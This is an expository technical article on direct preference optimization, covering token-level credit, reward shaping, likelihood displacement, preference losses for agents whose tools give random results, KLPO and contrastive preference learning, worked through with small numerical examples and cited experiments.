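The probabilities don't completely determine the logits. In the example, adding 1 to both logits after an opening b changes no probability. But it raises V(b) by 1, so the inferred reward for the opening b falls by 1 and the inferred reward for the next token rises by 1. The Q-function determines a single reward, while the policy is consistent with multiple rewards that differ by this kind of transfer between tokens.

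### Shaping, and where the reward was given

Such transfers are a case of reward shaping. Let Φ be any function of the text so far, and replace the reward by

r′(s, token) = r(s, token) + Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Let Φ be a function of the prompt and the tokens written so far. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999 that adding the change in Φ at each token to that token's reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged. If Φ is zero for finished responses, it also leaves people's comparisons unchanged, because the additions sum to −Φ(x) for every response to the same prompt x.

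Rearranging the earlier equation shows that a DPO model's token scores are shaped rewards, with V in the place of Φ:

β log( π*(token|s) / π_ref(token|s) ) = r(s, token) + V(s′) − V(s)

This is the advantage of the token. Rafailov and colleagues prove that every token reward has an equivalent in this form, so restricting the reward to advantages rules out no pattern of preferences. (Contrastive preference learning goes further and assumes that people judge advantages in the first place.)

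In the example, the whole reward for bb comes at its last token, yet the first b scores higher than the second (0.916 against 0.588) because it improved the prospects of reward more.

Other ways of giving the reward lead to the same scores. The table compares three, each of which gives bb a total reward of ln 9 and the other responses a total of zero.

| Where the reward falls | Opening b | a after b | b after b | V(b) | Score of opening b | Score of second b |
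|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the last token | 0 | 0 | 2.197 | 1.609 | 0.916 | 0.588 |
| Half on each b | 1.099 | −1.099 | 1.099 | 0.511 | 0.916 | 0.588 |
| On the opening b, with a refund if a follows | 2.197 | −2.197 | 0 | −0.588 | 0.916 | 0.588 |

For text in general, any two token rewards with the same total for every response differ only by shaping. Their difference, summed from the prompt to a given point, depends only on the text up to that point and is zero at the end of every response, so it is a valid potential Φ. No number of comparisons between whole responses can therefore determine where the reward was given, but they can determine how much each token changed the expected outcome.

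The comparisons determine even that only if they cover the possible responses well. The last section described a bad policy that mostly writes ab or ba but fits every comparison of bb with aa. It gives the opening b a score of 0.419 and the second b a score of −0.747, which has the wrong sign even though the response-level loss is as low as it can be.

One remedy is to collect judgments about parts of responses. In *2D-DPO*, Li, He and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 score every sentence for five qualities, such as correctness and clarity, and multiplied the log-ratios in each sentence by its score. These scores indicate which parts of a response are better or worse, which whole-response comparisons do not. The benefit was small. On the Arena-Hard benchmark, the win rate was 30.3% with one model, compared with 29.4% for DPO, and 27.0% with another, compared with 25.9%. The 95% confidence intervals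 extend about two points either way.

The weighting can also prevent the starting values of two responses from canceling, as DPO's derivation requires them to. Multiplying log-ratios by a score amounts to varying β, and the values still telescope if β depends only on the text so far. In *2D-DPO*, β depends on the sentence about to be written, so two responses to the same prompt can start with different weights.

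### Evidence that token scores find mistakes

Rafailov and colleagues tested whether a model trained only on whole-response comparisons assigns credit to the right tokens. They trained Pythia 2.8B with DPO on Reddit summaries and looked at its token scores for a post about a job offer. The post's writer had told an interviewer they expected a salary between $38,000 and $45,000, and was offered $38,000 for an entry-level job. The researchers edited a correct summary to describe a $250,000 offer for a management position.

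The token scores stood out at both errors and were about the same elsewhere. The second error stood out even though the model had already read the first, which suggests that the model wasn't treating everything after the first error as wrong. In two further examples, the scores stood out at an invented "busted knee" and an irrelevant iPhone. These examples are encouraging, but the researchers present them as qualitative evidence and don't report how often the scores identify an error.

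*Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) plots token scores for one pair of answers to a sorting question and finds that DPO fails to single out critical words such as "descending order". A modified method, DPO-BMC, singles them out more clearly. Despite the clear difference in token scores in this example, the two methods rank whole responses with similar accuracy on held-out comparisons (73.6% for DPO-BMC and 72.2% for DPO).

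In *Se-DPO*, Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026) measured how stable the scores are during training. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with DPO on 2,000 comparisons and tracked the tokens of 200 samples across 15 checkpoints. The tokens with the largest scores, positive or negative, early in training overlapped by 56% with those late in training. Two random selections of a fifth of the tokens, the share plotted in the paper, would overlap by about 20%, so the early scores partly carry over. But many of the tokens picked out as important early in a run would not be picked out at its end.

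The scores fluctuated most at positions where the reference model's next-token distribution had high entropy. The rank correlation between this entropy and the variance of the score over the second half of training was 0.86, so a large score at a high-entropy position may be noise.

Other researchers had found that token scores can give too much weight to punctuation and line breaks. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to examining the scores too early in training, since the ranking of tokens moves steadily closer to the final ranking. That is weak evidence, because the last checkpoint necessarily agrees with itself and a ranking can settle on the wrong tokens. Their benchmark results are more relevant. Weighting tokens by scores updated during training raised an eight-billion-parameter model's AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 40.8% to 50.6%, while its score on another benchmark, MT-Bench, fell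 from 8.2 to 6.9.

### Beam search as a search for reward

If the scores measure prospects, they should help in choosing what to write. Developers sometimes train a separate network to estimate V and use it to guide a search through possible continuations. Rafailov and colleagues show that a DPO model makes this network unnecessary. Take the rewards of the next few tokens, add β times their log-probabilities under the reference, and add the soft value of the state they lead to. By the telescoping argument, the total is

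V(x) + β log π*(those tokens | x)

V(x) is the same for every continuation, so ranking continuations by this total is the same as ranking them by their likelihood under the soft-optimal policy. Beam search does roughly this by repeatedly extending a set of partial texts, called beams, by one token and keeping a fixed number of the most likely results.

The researchers tested this on 256 held-out Reddit posts, using models trained at three values of β. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with the human-preferred ones. Five beams raised win rates by 10 to 15 percentage points over one beam. With still more beams, win rates fell and the summaries grew much longer. The researchers interpret the decline as over-optimization, in which a wider search finds text that the learned reward mistakenly scores highly.

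The interpretation is plausible, but the result doesn't establish it. More likely text may be better for reasons unrelated to DPO, and comparing beam widths for DPO models alone doesn't separate the two effects. The growth in length is also odd for a search over total log-likelihood, since each extra token can only lower the total. Many beam-search programs divide the total by the length, which would remove this penalty on longer text, but then the search no longer maximizes the quantity in the derivation.

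Even an exact search finds the response with the highest r + β log π_ref, which may not have the highest reward. In the example with β = 2, it would return aa, whose reward is zero.

Proxy tuning uses log-ratios from a small model to adjust a large one. It divides the small model's token probabilities after tuning by those before tuning, raises this ratio to some power, and multiplies the large model's token probabilities by the result. Rafailov and colleagues point out that the ratio encodes an advantage. This advantage reflects how the small reference model would continue, so it fits the large model only approximately.

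### Why preferred responses become less likely

DPO is supposed to make preferred responses more likely and rejected ones less likely. In practice, both often become less likely, with the rejected ones falling faster. *DPO-Shift* (2025) finds the same drop on test data, so it isn't confined to the training pairs. Rafailov and colleagues explain it with an identity that holds for any policy π:

E_ref[ β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ] = −β KL(π_ref ‖ π)

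E_ref is the average over responses drawn from the reference. Training starts with π = π_ref, so every implicit reward is zero. Once π has changed, the divergence on the right is positive, and the average implicit reward of the reference's own responses must be negative. (This is the reverse of the divergence in the training penalty, which averages over responses from π.)

In the example, the soft-optimal policy has a log-ratio of 1.504 for bb and −0.693 for every other output. The reference generates bb with probability only 1/8, so the average log-ratio under the reference is −0.418.

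The identity doesn't directly apply to preferred responses, which are only a subset of the reference's responses or, often, come from another source. Developers commonly fine-tune the reference on the preferred responses before DPO, as the original DPO paper recommends. If the reference learned to imitate them exactly, averaging over the reference would be the same as averaging over the preferred responses, and their average implicit reward would have to fall.

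The Reddit experiment fits this account. When the model was fine-tuned this way before DPO, the implicit rewards of both preferred and rejected responses fell. Without that fine-tuning, the rewards showed no clear trend, and those of the preferred responses stayed above zero.

The probability of preferred responses can also fall without this fine-tuning, even when training succeeds completely. Suppose that the reference in the example generates both responses in every pair and that people choose between them according to the Bradley-Terry model. Counting a tie as half a win, bb wins 85% of its comparisons, but it makes up only 21% of preferred responses because it is rare. At the optimum, the average log-ratio is −0.23 for a preferred response and −0.61 for a rejected one. Most preferred responses are mediocre ones that were chosen over an equally mediocre response, and they rightly lose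 probability to bb.

*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) derives a matching condition for single training steps. A step raises a response's likelihood if the response wins more often than the current model predicts, and lowers it if the response wins less often. Before training, the model predicts 50% for every response. In the example, bb wins 85% of the time and each of the others wins 45%, so by this condition the likelihood of bb should rise and that of the others should fall.

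A negative implicit reward for a preferred response is therefore no sign that the learned reward is bad.

### The rival account of likelihood displacement

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call the fall in the probability of preferred responses "likelihood displacement" and trace it to the network in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They trained models on a single prompt with one-token answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained the most probability. Similar falls occurred in models that hadn't first been fine-tuned on the preferred answers, so that step can't be the whole explanation.

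A language model turns the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden embedding, and stores another list for each token. The last layer computes a token's logit as the inner product of the two lists. In this account, training on a pair moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the preferred token's list minus the rejected token's list.

Suppose, for example, that each list has a single entry, which is 1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −2 for "Never". The direction for preferring "No" to "Never" is −1 − (−2) = 1. Moving the hidden embedding by 0.5 in this direction changes the logits by 0.5 for "Yes", −0.5 for "No" and −1 for "Never". This raises "No" relative to "Never", as the loss requires, but it also has the unwanted effect of raising "Yes" relative to both.

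For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity score called CHES from the hidden embeddings. It is the inner product of the two responses' summed embeddings, minus the squared norm of the preferred response's sum. They trained models on sets of 512 comparisons, grouped by score. The probability of the preferred responses fell more in groups with higher scores, and rose in the groups with the lowest scores. Simpler measures, such as the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, didn't predict the drop in probability.

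Displacement can make a model less safe. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct solely to refuse unsafe requests, using its own answers as data, but its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers in the pair were refusals. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores (here adjusted for length) prevented the drop. Adding a term that rewards imitation of the preferred answers also prevented it, but raised the refusal rate less than filtering the pairs did.

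Another proposed cause is the squeezing effect, which Yi Ren and Danica Sutherland described and *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) later examined. When training lowers the probability of an already unlikely response, most of that probability moves to the model's most likely output. *Gradient-Gated DPO* reports that in a run with Pythia-410M, the log-likelihood of preferred responses fell by 11.90, which means their likelihood fell by a factor of about 150,000. The log-likelihood of rejected responses fell by 26.35, while that of the most likely output rose by 5.85.

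Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) prove in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* that the DPO loss also follows from an objective whose penalty covers only the responses in the dataset. The policy can reduce this penalty by making those responses less likely. If some response outside the dataset has at least as high a reward as those in it, every response in the dataset ends up with at most 1/e, or about 37%, of its reference probability.

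Their experiment used the public Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the reference without first fine-tuning it on the preferred summaries, so the identity doesn't guarantee that the likelihood of those summaries falls. It fell anyway. Of the preferred summaries that became less likely in the first pass through the data, 99.63% kept becoming less likely in each of the next three. Over the same period, the model's win rate against its starting point dropped from 51.8% to 34.7%. With another model and dataset, only 36% kept becoming less likely, so the persistence isn't general.

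These explanations are compatible. The identity is exact, but it fixes only an average over the reference's responses, so it doesn't determine how far a given response's probability falls or which responses gain probability. The embedding account explains both better and has passed the more demanding tests. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026), which surveys the proposed causes, also identifies similar pairs as a likely main contributor. It notes that DPO tends to harm performance in mathematics and reasoning, where few responses are correct and lost probability is likely to go to wrong ones.

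Keeping the preferred responses likely doesn't guarantee a good result either. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, Yuan (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model with a length-normalized DPO loss plus a term for imitating the preferred responses. The average implicit reward of the preferred responses dipped briefly and ended near zero, and the drop in the rejected responses' reward accounted for at least 96% of the margin. The model's accuracy at sorting queries into five categories still fell by 30 percentage points. Yuan didn't train a version without the imitation term, so its role in either result remains uncertain.

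### Every language model is optimal for some reward

Rafailov and colleagues draw a striking conclusion from the one-to-one map, namely that a language model is always the optimal soft Q-function for some reward. The claim is true, but it takes very little to make it true. Choose any policy π that gives positive probability to the same tokens as the reference, and define the reward as β log(π/π_ref). Every soft value is then zero:

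V(s) = β log Σ π_ref(token|s) × π(token|s) / π_ref(token|s) = β log 1 = 0

The soft-optimal policy for this reward is π_ref × π/π_ref, which is π itself.

The construction also works for a network with random weights, for the OpenAI model that wrote only sexually explicit text because of a reversed sign, and for the OLMo model that moved its probability from "No" to "Yes". Each is optimal for the reward defined by its own log-ratios. The same holds for any positive β, with the reward rescaled to match, and for any reference that can produce the same text. The taxi data allowed the same trivial solution.

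So the claim alone doesn't show whether the reward is good. Rafailov and colleagues acknowledge that the reward may be badly behaved. They take the claim as a starting point and describe the remaining problem as fine-tuning the model so that its reward agrees with human preferences. Evidence of that agreement has to come from a source other than the policy that defines the reward.

We can give the claim content by restricting the rewards or by testing the reward on comparisons not used in training. Ziebart and colleagues restricted rewards to weighted sums of 22 road features, and most ways of driving through Pittsburgh are not soft-optimal for any such sum. As an example of testing, the bad policy that mostly writes ab or ba is optimal for its own log-ratios, which imply that people prefer ab to bb 76% of the time. Under the true reward, they do so 10% of the time, so a few dozen comparisons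 of ab with bb would reveal the error.

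## Agents whose tools give random results

Interpreting DPO's log-ratios as advantages assumes that each token determines the next state. This holds for plain text generation but often fails for agents, which are language models that act through tools such as search engines or talk to users over several turns. The same action by an agent can get different results, and the response-level and token-level formulas then no longer lead to the same policy.

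### Why the formulas agree for plain text

Let W(s) be the average of exp(r/β) over completions of the text s sampled from the reference, so that the soft value V(s) is β log W(s). The soft-optimal probability of a token is then

π*(token|s) = π_ref(token|s) × W(s′) / W(s)

where s′ is s with the token added. If we multiply these probabilities over a whole response, each W(s′) cancels with the W(s) of the next token. Only exp(r/β) from the end and Z from the beginning remain, which is the response-level formula. For bb in the four-response example, the factors are 1/4 × 5/2 and 1/2 × 9/5. The fives cancel, and the product is 0.5625.

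The KL penalty on a distribution over responses also equals the expected sum of the penalties at each token. This follows from the chain rule for KL divergence, which Cohen, Samanta and colleagues (2026) use in *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias*. Because a token policy can produce any distribution over responses, choosing the best distribution and choosing the best token policy are the same problem.

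If a tool's output is fully determined by the text so far, the terms still cancel. If the output is random, W varies with the result, and the terms cancel only if the probabilities of the results also change, but the policy can't control those probabilities.

### A tool call that may fail

Suppose an agent can call a tool or give a safe reply, and the reference gives each a probability of 0.5. The tool call succeeds half the time, for a reward of ln 9, and otherwise earns 0. The safe reply earns ln 4. Let β = 1, and apply the response-level formula to whole trajectories, meaning the agent's action together with the tool's result:

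| Trajectory | Reference probability | exp(reward) | Product | Probability after dividing by 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool call, success | 0.25 | 9 | 2.25 | 0.5 |
| Tool call, failure | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.056 |
| Safe reply | 0.5 | 4 | 2 | 0.444 |

This distribution gives the tool call a total probability of 0.556. No policy can produce the distribution, because the call succeeds 90% of the time in it but only 50% of the time in reality.

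The causal version of maximum entropy keeps the tool's true success rate. Its Q-value for the tool call is the average reward, (ln 9)/2 = ln 3. The tool call and the safe reply therefore have weights 3 and 4, so the policy chooses the tool call with probability 3/7, or 0.429. Tilting whole trajectories instead gives the tool call a value of ln 5, the logarithm of the average exponentiated reward. The safe reply's value is ln 4, so it ranks above the tool call under the causal method and below it under trajectory tilting.

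If an agent calls the tool with probability 0.556 and the tool succeeds at its true rate, the average reward minus penalty is 1.220. This is lower than the 1.242 from leaving the reference policy unchanged and the 1.253 from the causal policy. As β falls, tilting whole trajectories and the causal policy give increasingly different probabilities of calling the tool. At β = 0.1, the probabilities are 0.9994 and 0.053, respectively.

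According to Levine, an agent that follows the tilted values is risk-seeking. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) corrects this by considering only distributions that keep the environment's true probabilities and choosing the one with the smallest KL divergence from the tilted distribution. In the example, this gives 0.429.

Zhang gives an even simpler example, in which the agent has only one possible action and a fair coin flip determines whether it earns 0 or 1. The only possible policy earns 0.5 on average, but tilting the trajectory distribution at β = 1 raises the probability of earning 1 to 73%.

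Random results also limit what we can infer about rewards from a policy. The causal policy's log-ratios are −0.154 for the tool call and 0.134 for the safe reply. Their difference, ln 4 − ln 3, is the gap between the safe reply's reward and the tool call's average reward. We can't infer from it how that average divides between success and failure, because a tool call that always earned ln 3 would lead to the same policy.

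### KL-regularized policy optimization

Zhang designed KL-regularized policy optimization (KLPO) for training agents. An agent's task can take minutes, so the copy of the model that generates the data (the sampler) is often several updates behind the copy being trained (the trainer). Even when their weights are identical, the two can assign different probabilities to the same token because they run on different software. Many methods correct for the mismatch by multiplying each token's update by the ratio of the trainer's probability to the sampler's. These ratios can become extreme, and clipping them biases the update.

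KLPO uses the sampler as the reference. Write μ for the sampler and f for the improvement signal, which can be a reward or an advantage. The soft-optimal policy then satisfies an equation for every option z:

β log( π*(z) / μ(z) ) = f(z) − c, where c = β log E_μ[ exp(f/β) ]

KLPO trains the network to satisfy this equation by regressing the log-ratio on the improvement signal, minimizing the squared difference between the two sides on the sampler's data. The gradient isn't multiplied by the probability ratio, so KLPO doesn't need to clip that ratio.

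The constant c is β log Z, which is hard to compute. Averaging both sides of the equation over the sampler turns the left side into −β KL(μ ‖ π*), so

c = E_μ[f] + β KL(μ ‖ π*)

The policy π* is unknown during training, so KLPO uses the current trainer instead. The resulting constant gives the smallest squared error for that trainer, and it equals c once the trainer reaches π*. For the tool call and the safe reply, with signals ln 3 and ln 4, the mean is 1.242 and the KL term at the optimum is 0.010, which add up to the exact value, ln 3.5.

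Estimating the mean and the KL term for whole responses usually takes several responses per prompt. Token-level KLPO instead uses the sampler's advantage as its signal. The advantage averages zero, so only a KL term between two next-token distributions has to be estimated. One or two extra tokens drawn from the sampler at each position give an unbiased estimate. Zhang also proves that the final reward can replace the advantage when computing the gradient. Token-level KLPO can therefore learn from one response per prompt, without a separate value network.

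This replacement still works with random tools because least squares fits averages. If a tool call earns ln 9 half the time and 0 otherwise, the best fit is ln 3. The randomness makes the gradient noisier, but it adds only a constant to the expected loss, so the target for the tool call is still 0.429. Other results in the paper need deterministic transitions:

| Result | Holds with random tool outputs? |
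|---|---|
| Final rewards give the correct token-level gradient on average | Yes |
| Regression on soft Q-values, if they are known, leads to the causal policy | Yes |
| The token errors in a trajectory add up to the final reward minus terms that need no intermediate values | No |
| Token policies based on soft values multiply to the response-level formula | No |
| A perfect response-level fit has log-ratios that equal soft advantages divided by β | No |

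The last row matters most for inferring rewards, because it is the result that justifies reading a fine-tuned model's log-ratios as advantages.

### A different target even for plain text

Token-level KLPO does not target the response-level policy even when transitions are deterministic, because its signal measures the reward from continuing with the sampler's policy, not the soft Q-value. In the four-response example, with the reference as the sampler, bb therefore gets the earlier probability of 0.45 instead of 0.5625.

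The two targets differ in their normalizing constants. Both multiply the reference probability by the exponential of the reward, but the response-level target divides this product by 2 for every response, while the token-level target divides it by 1.5 for aa and ab and by 2.5 for ba and bb. Zhang shows that the targets coincide only if these accumulated constants are the same for every response to a prompt. Using soft Q-values as the signal would restore the response-level target for plain text, but this requires the soft value of every prefix, which the sampler's final rewards don't directly provide.

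Applying the response-level formula to a perfectly trained token-level KLPO model would therefore give the wrong reward. The log-ratios of bb and aa differ by ln 5.4, or 1.69, while the true reward gap is ln 9, or 2.20. In practice the data also come from several samplers, each with its own target, and training produces a compromise between those targets, so no single reference gives the right log-ratios.

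The paper contains no experiments, and Zhang lists large-scale evaluation as a next step. The proofs concern averages over unlimited data, so it remains open whether the method trains agents better than clipped ratios do.

### Preference losses for several turns

Preference optimization for agents compares trajectories, which include text written by tools or users. The simplest approach applies the DPO loss to the whole trajectory, as if the model had written all of it, which brings back the problem with tilting. If the reference model predicts the tool's results accurately, the loss is lowest when the trained model calls the tool with probability 0.556 and predicts success with probability 0.9.

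Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, mask the tool's text instead. Their loss sums the log-ratios of only the model's own tokens. The tool's output stays in the context, so it still affects what the model writes next. They trained four models to solve math problems with a Python interpreter, treating trajectories that reached the right answer as preferred. Each table cell gives accuracy on grade-school problems (GSM8K), then on harder ones (MATH).

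| Model | Before preference training | DPO on the whole trajectory | DPO with tool text masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 77.5% / 46.1% | 81.7% / 48.9% | 83.9% / 51.2% |
| CodeGemma 1.1 7B | 77.3% / 46.4% | 79.1% / 48.9% | 81.5% / 50.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 77.8% / 42.7% | 79.8% / 45.1% | 82.3% / 47.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 84.1% / 51.0% | 85.2% / 53.1% | 86.3% / 54.5% |

Masking the interpreter's messages improved every model by 1 to 2.5 percentage points. However, the code determines the interpreter's output, so the gains are weak evidence about random tools. Xiong and colleagues attribute them to no longer training the model to predict those messages, which can be long and strange when the code is bad. The choice of reference mattered more in Gemma 1.1, the one model where they tested it. The model scored 4.0 points lower on GSM8K and 3.2 lower on MATH when they kept the original reference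 for all three rounds of training instead of updating it each round.

Masking is common in agent training. *Training a Generally Curious Agent* (2025) also computes its multi-turn DPO loss only on the agent's tokens. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) masks tool feedback in GRPO because this text differs from what the model would write.

### What masking leaves uncorrected

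Masking removes the tool's text from the loss but not the effect of luck on the reward. Xiong and colleagues show that for the soft-optimal policy, with the reward at the end,

reward = β Σ log-ratios of the actions + V(x) + Σ ( V(s′) − E[V(s′)] )

The last sum, the luck term, measures how much better or worse the tool's results were than expected. It is zero if the results are deterministic, and V(x) cancels as in ordinary DPO. In the example, the luck term is ln 3 after a success and −ln 3 after a failure. The masked loss omits this term, so it wrongly gives both outcomes the same implicit reward.

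Under the Bradley-Terry model, a successful tool call beats the safe reply 69% of the time and a failed one beats it 20% of the time. The masked loss can fit only the average, 44.6%, so with β = 1 the trained policy calls the tool with probability 0.446, while the causal policy calls it with probability 0.429. This error is small, but if the reward for success were ln 900, the masked loss would give a probability of 0.598 and the causal policy 0.882. A preference loss averages the chances of winning, which can't exceed one however large the reward. KLPO's least squares averages the rewards themselves, but it needs numerical rewards, not just comparisons.

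Xiong and colleagues suggest training a value network to estimate the luck term and adding the estimate to the loss as a margin. With exact values, this would restore 0.429 in the example. They leave the method for future work and note that it makes the distinction between direct preference learning and reinforcement learning less clear.

Other work assumes there is no luck term. *DRIFT* (2026) trains models to correct their answers over several turns, but the simulated user always responds to a wrong answer with the same kind of message. In *Building Coding Agents via Entropy-Enhanced Multi-Turn Preference Optimization*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) write their objective for random tool outputs but derive the loss for deterministic ones, arguing that running code is deterministic. That assumption is reasonable for a sealed programming environment, but much less so for a live search engine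 or a human user.

Yu and colleagues also add an entropy bonus to the KL penalty, which changes how to read the log-ratios. With weight γ on the penalty and λ on the bonus, the optimum is proportional to

π_ref^(γ/(γ+λ)) × exp( r/(γ+λ) )

If the weights are equal, this takes the square root of the reference probabilities. If two solutions both pass the tests and the reference makes one four times as likely as the other, it is only twice as likely after training. Inferring rewards from ordinary log-ratios would then give the rarer solution a higher reward, although the rewards are equal.

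Luck also makes it harder to assign credit to single actions. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) points out that a loss based on the final outcome gives every action in a trajectory the same supervision, whatever each one contributed. *RTPO* (2026) adds that trajectories from the same prompt can reach very different states by a given turn, so comparing their final results mixes the quality of that turn with what happened before and after it. *Davinci-Tool* (2026) compares two alternative turns that follow the same context, and only those turns enter its DPO loss. This removes differences that arose earlier, but the label still depends on how each trajectory ended, so a lucky result later can make the worse turn the preferred one.

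## Contrastive preference learning from judgments of regret

A person comparing two pieces of an agent's behavior can judge the agent's results or its decisions. For example, buying a lottery ticket that happens to win has a good result but is a bad decision. The preference losses described so far assume that people judge results, whereas contrastive preference learning (CPL) assumes that they judge decisions. Luck doesn't distort judgments of decisions, but people need to know much more to make them.

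### Reward collected or regret

Robotics researchers usually ask people to compare segments, which are short stretches of longer runs. The common model of these judgments sums the rewards in each segment to get its partial return, then puts the difference between the two partial returns into the Bradley-Terry model. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) uses regret instead. The regret of an action is V − Q, the amount by which it falls short of optimal behavior. A segment's regret is the sum of its actions' regrets, which equals the negative sum of their advantages.

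In one of their illustrations, a car speeds toward a brick wall, but the segment ends before the crash. Another car escapes a crash with a scrape. The scrape reduces reward, but the coming crash hasn't yet, so the car about to crash has the higher partial return even though the car that escaped has the lower regret.

The four-response example shows the same difference in numbers. Suppose a person compares two one-token segments, the opening b and the opening a. Neither has earned any reward, so partial return predicts that the person picks b half the time. The soft advantages are ln 2.5 for b and −ln 2 for a. They differ by ln 5, so the regret model predicts b with probability 5/6, or 0.833, because bb is still possible. (Knox and colleagues use ordinary optimal values, which ignore penalties, and these would give 0.9.)

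The two models predict the same preferences between complete responses to the same prompt. The advantages along bb and aa differ by ln 9, and so do the rewards. The predictions can differ only if segments stop early, start in different states or involve random results.

Comparisons by regret can also provide information that comparisons by partial return don't. In a maze where the agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches the exit, adding 2 points to every step makes it best never to leave. This adds the same amount to all segments of equal length, so comparisons by partial return stay the same, while comparisons by regret change because different actions are now optimal. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons by regret always determine which policies are optimal, and that comparisons by partial return sometimes don't. Even comparisons by regret don't determine the reward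 itself, since reward shaping leaves every advantage unchanged.

### The delivery study

To find out which model describes people's preferences better, Knox and colleagues taught Amazon Mechanical Turk workers a delivery game on a ten-by-ten grid. A van earned $50 for reaching its destination and lost $50 for hitting a sheep. Each move cost $1 or $2 depending on the road surface, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. After practicing, each person compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments. The researchers removed people who had misunderstood the game, which left 1,812 judgments from 50 people.

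The average log-loss was 0.57 for the regret model, 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for always guessing 50%. The regret model fits better, but neither model predicts individual judgments well. Some of the loss is unavoidable, because people could answer "same", and that answer has a loss of at least 0.69 under any model. In a separate test on pairs with a fixed difference in partial return, people still tended to prefer the segment that improved the van's prospects more, which partial return can't explain.

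With about 20 to 90 judgments, rewards learned under the regret model also led to near-optimal driving more often than those learned under the partial return model, though with 180 or more, both models always did. The researchers had collected some of the pairs specifically to help the partial return model, and without those pairs it produced policies worse than random driving.

But the participants knew the rules and the dollar value of everything on the map, which is most of what a person needs to judge regret. Few people who rate robots or chatbots know that much. The game was also deterministic, so the study could not show whether people overlook the role of luck when they judge behavior.

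### Replacing advantages with log-probabilities

The regret model is awkward to use directly. Computing a regret requires the optimal values for the current reward estimate, and these change whenever the estimate does. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, avoid this step with the soft-optimal formula. With an entropy bonus and no reference policy, the formula gives

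A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s) = β log π*(a|s)

They replace every advantage in the regret model with the log-probability on the right, and put a trainable policy π_θ in the place of π*. Writing τ⁺ for the preferred segment and τ⁻ for the other, the loss is

L(θ) = −E[ log σ( β Σ_τ⁺ log π_θ(a|s) − β Σ_τ⁻ log π_θ(a|s) ) ]

Each sum runs over the actions in a segment. The general version discounts later actions, but the main experiments don't. Training is ordinary supervised learning on a fixed set of comparisons, with no reward model, value network or reinforcement learning.

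In the example with β = 1, people prefer the opening b to the opening a five times in six, so the loss is lowest when the policy makes b five times as likely as a. That gives b a probability of 5/6, the same as under the soft-optimal policy with a uniform reference (1/12 for ba plus 9/12 for bb). Hejna and colleagues also describe a version that uses log-ratios to a reference policy. With the original reference, this version gives b a probability of 5/8, again matching the soft-optimal policy.

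### Random results

The token-level derivation of DPO requires deterministic transitions because it sums rewards and relies on the soft values cancelling. CPL sums advantages instead, so it does not need this cancellation. The equation A = β log π* holds separately in each state, and Q already averages over the possible next states.

The tool call earns ln 9 half the time and nothing otherwise, while the safe reply earns ln 4. A person who judges by regret scores the call at its average reward, ln 3, whether or not it succeeded. They prefer the call to the safe reply with probability 3/7, or 0.429, and CPL fits the causal policy, which makes the call with the same probability.

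However, this protection depends on how people judge, not on the loss. If they judge by results, a policy trained with CPL makes the call with probability 0.446, the same as with the masked DPO loss for agents, because the two losses are identical for these two options. The methods differ here only in what they assume about the labels.

### What the proofs guarantee

Hejna and colleagues prove that CPL always learns a consistent advantage function, meaning one that is the optimal advantage for some reward. An unconstrained network trained to output advantages may not. It could fit the comparison of b with a by scoring them ln 5 and 0, but no reward has those optimal advantages, because the exponentials of A/β must add up to one and these add up to 6. CPL's scores would be ln(5/6) and ln(1/6) instead, because a policy's probabilities always add up to one.

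Setting r = β log π gives a reward that fits the policy π. The same construction makes every language model optimal for some reward, so it guarantees little in either case.

A further theorem shows that CPL recovers the soft-optimal policy for people's reward if people follow the regret model, the comparisons are unlimited and cover all segments, and the network can represent that policy. Matching every preference probability fixes the differences between segments' total advantages. The requirement that the policy's action probabilities sum to one then removes any leftover constant and separates the totals into advantages for single actions.

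DPO is the special case of CPL in which each segment is a single action and both segments start from the same state. If the action is a whole response, its advantage is r(x,y) − V(x). V(x) cancels as before, and the log-ratio version of CPL becomes the DPO loss. Because of this cancellation, we can't tell from ordinary chatbot comparisons whether people judge by reward or by regret.

### Actions missing from the data

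As with DPO, many policies can fit a limited dataset equally well. Hejna and colleagues give an example with three actions, where the data compare only the first two and people prefer each equally often. A policy that assigns the actions probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 then has the same loss as one that assigns 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8.

To break such ties, they multiply the rejected segment's sum of log-probabilities by a number λ between zero and one. If β = 1 and λ = 0.5, the loss is 0.88 for the policy that keeps to the judged actions and 1.43 for the other. Without λ, it is 0.69 for both.

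This regularizer makes advantages read from the policy less accurate. In the comparison of b with a, λ = 0.5 raises the best-fitting probability of b from 0.833 to about 0.87, even with unlimited data, so the log-probabilities overstate how much better b is.

### Robot tasks with synthetic labels

Hejna and colleagues tested CPL on six simulated robot-arm tasks from the MetaWorld benchmark, such as opening a drawer and pressing a button. They collected behavior from partially trained policies, whose success rates ranged from 16% to 60%, and cut it into 64-step segments. One kind of dataset had 2,500 segments with every pair compared, and the other had 20,000 segments with only 10,000 comparisons. The policies received either numerical descriptions of the scene or small images.

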